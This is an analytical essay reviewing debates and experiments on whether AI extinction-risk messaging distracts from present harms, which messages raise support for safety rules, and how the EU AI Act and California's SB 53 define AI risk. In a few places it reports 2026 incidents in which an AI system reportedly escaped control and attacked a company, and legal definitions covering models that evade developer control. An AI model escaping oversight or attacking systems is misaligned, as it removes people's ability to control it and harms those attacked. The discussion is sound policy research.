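The best-known version of this claim is a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", published a month after the one-sentence extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". They thought the spectre of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors also objected that doomsday talk fed a race between nations and let a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

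In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender treated the danger of extinction as imaginary and any attention to it as wasted. The real harms they listed include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They accused corporate labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention". Their example was the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender called toothless.

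Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, explained in the science magazine Undark why companies might prefer to focus on the distant danger of extinction. Fixing today's systems takes staff and money, and the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics teams. He predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. A technology that could end the world also sounds like one that no business can ignore and no country can leave to China. Calo thought most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere. He answered people who ask why society can't deal with both kinds of danger by saying that money and attention are finite, which the word "priority" in the statement seems to imply.

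The idea that stories about extinction reduce concern for present harms combines several claims. Readers may worry less about bias after reading about extinction. Editors, funders and regulators may give bias less space, money and time, even if readers worry as much as before. Companies may profit from either effect, whether or not they planned it.

Critics renewed the charge in response to the warnings of 2026. In May Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarming statements fitted a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In September Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accused insiders of invoking extinction to make their work seem supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) made a similar point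 about marketing a few weeks later in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

### The replies

The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature*'s editors in another scientific journal. He started from the rule in risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Doctors in an emergency room accept many false alarms to avoid missing one heart attack. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100.

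Price suggested using commercial aviation's safety record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. By that standard, anyone who wants to set the danger aside must be almost certain that it is negligible, and Price argued that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain. He also considered the objection that his rule would forbid nearly anything if someone imagined a big enough disaster. He answered that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

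This argument works well against people who call the danger too speculative to discuss. It works less well against the charge of distraction, because a real danger can still take attention away from other problems. Price's main response to that charge was that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that a coordinated approach makes better use of limited time and money.

Swoboda and colleagues examined each premise of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They found little support for any of these premises. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2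 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Tobacco and energy executives have also dominated debates about their own industries, usually by playing down the risks. And in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument implies.

One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Much of their case is that the charge lacks evidence, which does not show that it is false. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that would achieve nothing.

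In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responded to the claim about motives by arguing that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or higher. This is good evidence against a corporate plot. But Calo had already granted that most signatories were sincere, and a warning takes up the same amount of news coverage whether or not it is sincere.

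### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction reduce readers' concern for present harms. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

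Each study had four main groups. One read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome on up to three measures:

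- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI will cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the question might mix up likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

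The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. It also includes adjusted p-values, a stricter standard that the researchers used because they had 69 hypotheses across the three studies. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
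| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the question in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 points and was not significant after adjustment. The headlines did not lower belief that AI could cause immediate harms. In Study 1 they raised it, perhaps because alarming news about a technology makes all its dangers seem more real, but the evidence for a rise was weaker in Study 3.

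One result does fit the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Three weeks later, Study 3 found a small rise instead. It had more participants, and each rated every statement, whereas each person in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. Judging by its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, Study 3 could have missed a drop of about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.42.

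The drop in Study 2 was therefore probably a fluke, at least among Americans. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, but Study 3 had no British participants, so the effect may exist only in Britain.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two about equal in impact, which is strange if they took the statements about existential risk literally. Some may have imagined something less severe than extinction, or rated every serious harm near the top of the scale.

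### What the headline experiments leave open

People in these experiments read five headlines in one sitting. Someone who follows the news sees hundreds over several years, and a change too small to measure after one sitting could add up. The experiments also took place two years before the break-ins and the insiders' warnings of 2026, when there was less reason to believe AI could escape human control.

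Compared with the control group, people who saw the extinction headlines had extra reading, so they did not miss a story about bias. In a newspaper, a front-page story on extinction may replace one on wrongful arrests, and readers who never hear of the arrests cannot worry about them. A more realistic experiment would have some people read about extinction and others read about immediate harms, then measure the difference in their concern about immediate harms.

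In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers also had people rank the outcomes, which is a better test of priorities, but the article's conclusions are based on the ratings. Hoes's summary is more careful than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present ...".

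Most importantly, the experiments measured individuals' concern, while Hanna and Bender were writing about regulators and Calo about money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, also makes this distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and institutions' agendas.

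### Searches, grants and policies

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an observational analysis, posted online in late 2023, of whether the pause letter and the extinction statement had wider effects. Its author works in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the people who worry about existential risk.

The analysis used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether searches for existential risk from AI reduced searches for 14 other topics, people and organisations, while allowing for general interest in AI. For ten, the estimate was too close to zero to show an effect in either direction. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, went up with interest in existential risk. Searches for "copyright" and, very slightly, "AI ethics" went down. These estimates are reliable only if nothing unmeasured influenced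 both kinds of search, which the author admitted is unlikely.

Other measures showed similar results. Well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1.1 million over two. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The AI Safety Summit in Britain fits the distraction hypothesis better, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to extinction. The analysis gave this less weight because an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers.

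These figures cover only a few months, and foundations often take longer to decide on a grant. ChatGPT also multiplied interest in all AI topics, so the campaigners could have gained attention and money while their share of the total fell. The analysis did not compare spending on the two kinds of work.

In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, about 7% of the articles that described a harm from AI mentioned existential risk, so up to October 2024 it took up too little news space to displace much else. The headings that Axios dropped between 2023 and September 2026 are weak evidence that this has changed, because they come from only two articles on one site.

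### Longer arguments and human-like language

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied people who heard the argument for extinction risk at greater length than a headline allows. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and the study matched the answers of 89 who completed anonymous surveys both before and after the event.

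The audience was already alarmed before the event. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 50.5%, assuming companies carry on largely unimpeded. Afterwards the average was 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change theirs. Newcomers' estimates changed most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

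The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice, or from the pressure to agree with a speaker one has just heard. The participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Another forty people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the reported average rise is too high. Soares also helped to write up the results of his own talk. The survey had no questions about bias, fraud or jobs, so it cannot show whether concern about extinction distracts people from present harms. Its results are consistent with the finding that arguments about extinction raise concern about extinction.

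Critics also object to human-like language such as "how they think" because it may make machines seem to have minds, which could make a rogue AI easier to imagine and hide the people responsible for the system. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans recruited through Prolific. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems, in a version with human-like language or one without it. For instance, the
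version without it replaced "how they think and make the decisions they do" with "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer and the AI itself were for various harms, and gave their views on loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect from human-like language on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including responsibility and loss of control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. As with the headlines, the study took place in a single sitting, and the researchers noted that small effects could still build up over time.

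A separate group of 97 people read extracts from articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about three times as likely if their view of developers' responsibility had not changed as if it had. This is some evidence against the charge that talk of catastrophe suits the industry by shifting blame from companies to their machines.

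## Which messages raise support for which safety measures

Campaigners for AI safety laws disagree about what to tell people first. Some open with jobs and children, which people already worry about, while others open with the danger they fear most, usually human extinction. Both sides can point to experiments, but some experiments ranked messages against one another and others measured whether a message changed support for a law. A message can do badly on one test and well on the other.

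### The case for everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest argument for starting with everyday harms. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want laws to reduce that risk. But AI ranks low on the public's list of problems, and when voters are not paying attention, lobbyists and officials largely decide policy. Three years of warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement by autumn 2025. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until that August, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

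An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages of similar length on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The method, maximum difference scaling, shows people a few items at a time and asks for the most and the least compelling. Suppose a woman sees four messages, about a layoff, a chatbot that harmed a child, a terrorist's biological weapon and human extinction. She picks the layoff as most compelling and extinction as least. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, because the layoff beats the other three and both the child and the weapon beat extinction. Only the order of the child and the weapon remains unknown. Each person in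 the study judged 15 random sets of four, and so saw each message about three times. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

Score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last, behind inequality and mental health. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme across all demographic groups. This slightly overstates the result, because existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

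The method makes people set priorities, but it doesn't measure whether a message changes anyone's mind. Because people choose one "most" and one "least" from every set, the average score across all the messages is about zero, and some must score below zero even if all 18 would move people to act. If a message about jobs raised support for safety tests by nine points and one about extinction raised it by six, the extinction message could lose most of its comparisons and still be effective.

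People may also misjudge what would persuade them. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages per theme, a single message can also greatly lower a theme's average. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so low that without it the theme's average would have risen to zero.

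All four researchers work for organisations with an interest in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which works to mobilise the public on AI, one for the communications agency Blue State and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They also wrote the messages. However, they say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so this is not a result they would obviously have wanted.

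### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, which they drew from research on other subjects and did not test on AI.

Avoiding thoughts of death does not seem to be the main reason messages about extinction did badly. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. Messages about weapons of mass destruction should then have done as badly as those about extinction, but they scored higher. Messages about children did well even though focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that is full of reminders of death, with changing public opinion.

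People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which may explain why some doubt scenarios like *AI 2027*, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This tendency explains less about responses to short messages, which can warn of extinction without requiring readers to extrapolate growth.

**Lack of personal connection.** People remember information better when it relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation fits the success of messages about jobs and children better than the other two do. But Americans aged 65 and over, many retired, were among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs. They were probably thinking of their children and grandchildren, so concern for others may matter as much as concern for oneself.

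A British trial supports that reading. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from the research organisation Social Change Lab, proposed message experiments with eight conditions each in Britain and the United States. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder new to the field, reports what the organisation found among 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about randomly assigned harms, then showed how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Harms did better if they were happening now or hurt people whom readers felt responsible for.

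The scale seems to be relative, with the strongest message set at 100, so warnings of extinction may still have moved some people despite scoring 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The essay also compares a London protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew more than 1,800 signatures. This evidence is weaker because signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest.

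Messages about jobs also ranked first in the American test but far behind messages about the environment in the British one. The difference could be national, but the American test had no environmental messages. As with counts of news coverage, the ranking depends on which dangers the researchers included.

### Warnings of catastrophe that worked

The best evidence for direct warnings comes from an experiment that compared them with no message instead of with other messages. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One discussed only the danger, one emphasized promising work to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

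The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for the agency was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were too small to be meaningful. Support for a six-month pause on some AI development rose most after the fearful article.

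The effect of fear therefore varied by measure. People who felt more afraid were more supportive of both the agency and the pause. Support for the agency also depended on whether people thought regulation would work, which the hopeful article encouraged, while people who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause. Ending on what can be done might therefore suit a campaigner who wants a regulator better than one who wants a pause.

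Roniger called her work highly imperfect and said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the texts may have caused the differences. She also remarked that Republicans saw more risk than others but supported regulation less, so raising alarm does not always raise support for a law.

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of American and Dutch audiences, found widespread support for government regulation among people who had become more aware of the danger. This is weaker evidence that warnings raise support, because people who respond to a warning may already have been more open to regulation.

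Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the newest tests, which were focus groups held in late July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Dial-test participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows researchers when a script gains or loses their support.

The script for the first round warned of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of the Hugging Face break-in became public, and Engagious replaced the references to the executives with a plain account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They now found the future dangers plausible and brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* without dismissing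 the subject as fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested that much of the population might be inherently unable to engage with existential risk. The August groups are evidence against that. They fit better with another idea in the same paper, the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Until July 2026, campaigners had no widely known case of an AI system escaping and attacking a company to describe.

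Engagious published no figures on how many people took part or how far the dials moved, and it had no control group. Some of the improvement may also have come from other changes it made to the script between rounds. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising.

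In the first round, participants backed six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a kill switch for emergencies
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does not
- more say for citizens over data centres

If that holds among voters generally, campaigners for these measures do not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted the specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

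### How far an article can move opinion

Academic experiments, which use larger samples and control groups, find that stories about AI change beliefs much more than they change support for laws. In May 2024 researchers had about 3,000 Americans read a mock news article on AI's benefits, a similar article on its risks, or only a short definition. The risk article, which covered health care, jobs, education and surveillance, lowered belief that AI would have good effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. The benefits article made people more optimistic without reducing their support for regulation.

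Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar gap with a single theme, AI's effect on the environment. Among 2,142 Americans, all but a control group read a short text about either the energy AI consumes or the energy it can save, attributed to a scientist or a journalist. The text about energy consumption made people's view of AI's environmental effects 29.4 points more negative on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies rose by 5.4 points.

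In both experiments, the risk message moved beliefs by about 13% to 15% of the scale's length and support for regulation by about 3%. One reason may be that support was already high, and most people who could easily be persuaded already agreed. The control group in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment averaged 42 on the question about rules, well above the neutral point of zero. In an early 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

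Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. This is consistent with the dial tests, where conservatives distrusted warnings from technology executives, because scientists and journalists, unlike executives, do not profit from the product they describe.

A single line about AI's dangers can have little effect on support for developing it. In an earlier experiment, published by Bingaman and colleagues in 2021, support was 58% among people who read no message and 55% among those who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The length of a message probably matters, and so does how soon it says the effects will come. Choi found in 2023 that people saw more risk in AI when they read about its effects in the near future than in the distant future, which supports the worry that calling a danger "long-term" makes it sound less serious.

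### What people ask for after hearing about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which was about work and involved 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. All but a control group read a fictitious politician's statement on automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.

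In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The results were similar in all three countries.

The effect was much less specific when people chose among policies. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so the warning about jobs did not steer people towards any of these. But it produced more support for a robot tax than the optimistic statement did. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of a language model doing their own most frequent task. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

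Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign one of three petitions, and 45% of the control group said yes. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that share by about three percentage points. The balanced statement therefore increased support for government action but made people less willing to petition for it. Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign a petition on Change.org, which is a reason to be careful with studies that measure only what people say they would do.

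The table shows the main policy results. None of these questions was about safety tests for frontier models, the most advanced systems. Roniger's question about an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale, comes closest.

| Message | Policy question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, Roniger | A federal agency like the one for medicines | Higher after all three articles |
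| Catastrophe, Roniger | A six-month pause | Highest after the fearful article |
| Mixed risks, May 2024 | Federal regulation | +0.21 on a seven-point scale |
| Environmental costs, Brodeur and colleagues | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 on a scale from −100 to 100 |
| Job losses, Battiston and colleagues | Any government intervention | +6.7 percentage points |
| Job losses, Battiston and colleagues | Regulation of large technology companies | Slight rise, much as after the optimistic statement |

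A message about jobs may also persuade only some readers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Heinrich and Witko in which a warning that AI would replace jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only 24% could pick the correct description of how language models work. In Bullock and colleagues' own 2023 survey, Americans who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing it down and banning some of it, though this is only a correlation.

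Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested support for different rules instead of the effects of messages. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of hypothetical regulations. The regulations varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately. Favouring safety over innovation raised a regulation's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky.

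Each set of proposals concerned AI at work, in policing or in war. People preferred safety to innovation in all three areas, but they preferred governments to companies only in policing and war, and had no clear preference between the two for AI at work. A campaign about jobs could therefore raise demand for safety without raising demand for public oversight, which tests of frontier models would normally require. Lundgren and Tallberg gave everyone a balanced account of risks and benefits, so their results show how preferences differ between topics. They did not test whether a campaign would widen that difference.

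*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) presents a video script about jobs that has little to do with frontier models. The script says AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It promises anyone who loses a job to AI a new one, protected income of up to $250,000, free family healthcare and secure housing, paid for by the companies and billionaires who profit from AI. In tests of more than 1,000 videos, this kind of AI populism raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

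The tests did not measure support for any AI safety measure, and the script mentions none. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, objects that research on employment comes nowhere near the 75% figure, and that the company was measuring how well a false claim wins votes. The criticism of the figure is fair. Testing an exaggerated warning also gives little evidence of how an accurate one would perform.

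Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over chatbots and suicide could produce compulsory tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophe. But they concede that a campaign could end with only age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. The LessWrong essay calls this spillover from everyday concerns to broader rules its least proven claim.

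### Whether to say the worst first

The remaining disagreement is partly about strategy and partly about honesty. The LessWrong essay argues that campaigners should work with people who oppose data centres because of their water and electricity bills, and states, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." A resident who later learned that her allies were mainly worried about extinction might feel used.

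Supporters of direct warnings would argue, roughly, that anyone who believes AI could kill everyone should say so. They would say that people can cope with frightening news and have a right to it, and that hardly anyone who learned about climate change in the 1990s now wishes scientists had kept quiet. In their view, people angry about layoffs will settle for a retraining fund, but people who understand the risk of losing control of AI will ask why anyone may build such a system without proving it safe. They would add that warnings are more credible when people who build the technology give them plainly and against their own interests.

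Events in 2026 strengthened this case. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said publicly that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, a concern that a message about layoffs could not have conveyed. Even the LessWrong essay credits the extinction message with persuading more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures, after a campaign by ControlAI's three-person team.

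However, attention does not prove support, and the parliamentarians heard the argument from people who had time to explain it. Fortune counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023. The response to this one was unusual, probably in part because the break-ins had just given people an example.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who opposes the campaigners, also values candour. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. If legislators come to share his suspicion, campaigners who choose a message because it tested well could lose some of the trust they need to argue for complicated rules.

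Those who lead with everyday harms can answer that the harms are real and that mentioning them first isn't lying. Trippenbach and colleagues also want campaigners to connect each harm openly to the need for general rules. The script Engagious recommends combines the two approaches. It opens with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves to the Hugging Face break-in and then to catastrophe, and ends with specific laws.

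A single experiment could settle much of the strategic question by randomly assigning people to read about jobs, harm to children, extinction or the combined sequence, or to read nothing. The extinction message would need to include the break-ins, since a version without a real example would be at a disadvantage in 2026. Everyone would then say whether they supported measures such as tests of frontier models before release, incident reporting, a pause, retraining for workers and age limits on chatbots. Each question would include the main argument against the measure.

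People would also have to choose among the measures, because many would otherwise agree to all of them. Maximum difference scaling would work well for this. A real petition for each measure would show who was willing to act, and a second survey a month later would show whether the messages' effect had lasted.

About seven in ten American voters already support compulsory safety tests. Detecting a five-point change from that level would require roughly 1,300 people in each of the five groups. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, and at that rate the first survey would cost around $54,000.

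To test the argument about honesty, the researchers could tell some of the people who read about jobs or children that the message came from a group whose main fear is extinction, then ask again about trust and support. If both fell sharply, leading with everyday harms would be risky even as a strategy. If both held steady, supporters of direct warnings could still argue that people deserve to hear the main reason first, but not that campaigners lose support by delaying it.

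## How groupings of danger appear in law

Legislators who want to act on a danger must first define it. Like journalists, they put some harms under one heading and leave others out, but their choices have legal force because a company has duties only for the harms inside the definition.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mostly groups AI systems by what people use them for, and sets stricter duties for uses that lawmakers consider more dangerous. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. Amendments to it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They changed several of the dates in the table, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out.

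| Tier | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, apps that make nude images of real people without consent | None may be sold or used | February 2025 for the original bans, 2 December 2026 for the ban on sexual images |
| High-risk | Software that screens job applicants or borrowers | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts |
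| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on sale |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | None specific to AI | Not applicable |

A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale harm. The EU's AI Office took on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, and ComplexDiscovery noted that the amendments did not change that date.

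The high-risk tier includes employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Credit counts as an essential service, so the tier covers the loan applicant's case. That case is about as immediate as AI harms get, but the high-risk rules will not apply for another year. They were originally due to apply in August 2026, and Orrick attributes the delay partly to the lack of technical standards for companies to follow. Most systems already on the market by December 2027 will be exempt until someone substantially modifies them, so a lender that installs a biased model next year could keep using it.

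The amendments moved faster on sexual deepfakes. The new ban covers tools built to make such images and general tools that can be expected to produce them because their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release mostly about simplifying rules for business, presents the ban as a protection of fundamental values.

### "Catastrophic risk" in three American states

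California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, groups dangers by size. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

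- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This heading merges misuse with loss of control, and it gives 51 serious injuries the same legal status as human extinction. It also leaves out some very large harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes, the deaths would not come from a single incident or involve any of the three kinds of conduct. A cyberattack that human hackers directed step by step would fall outside the second item, however much damage it did.

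SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law does not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

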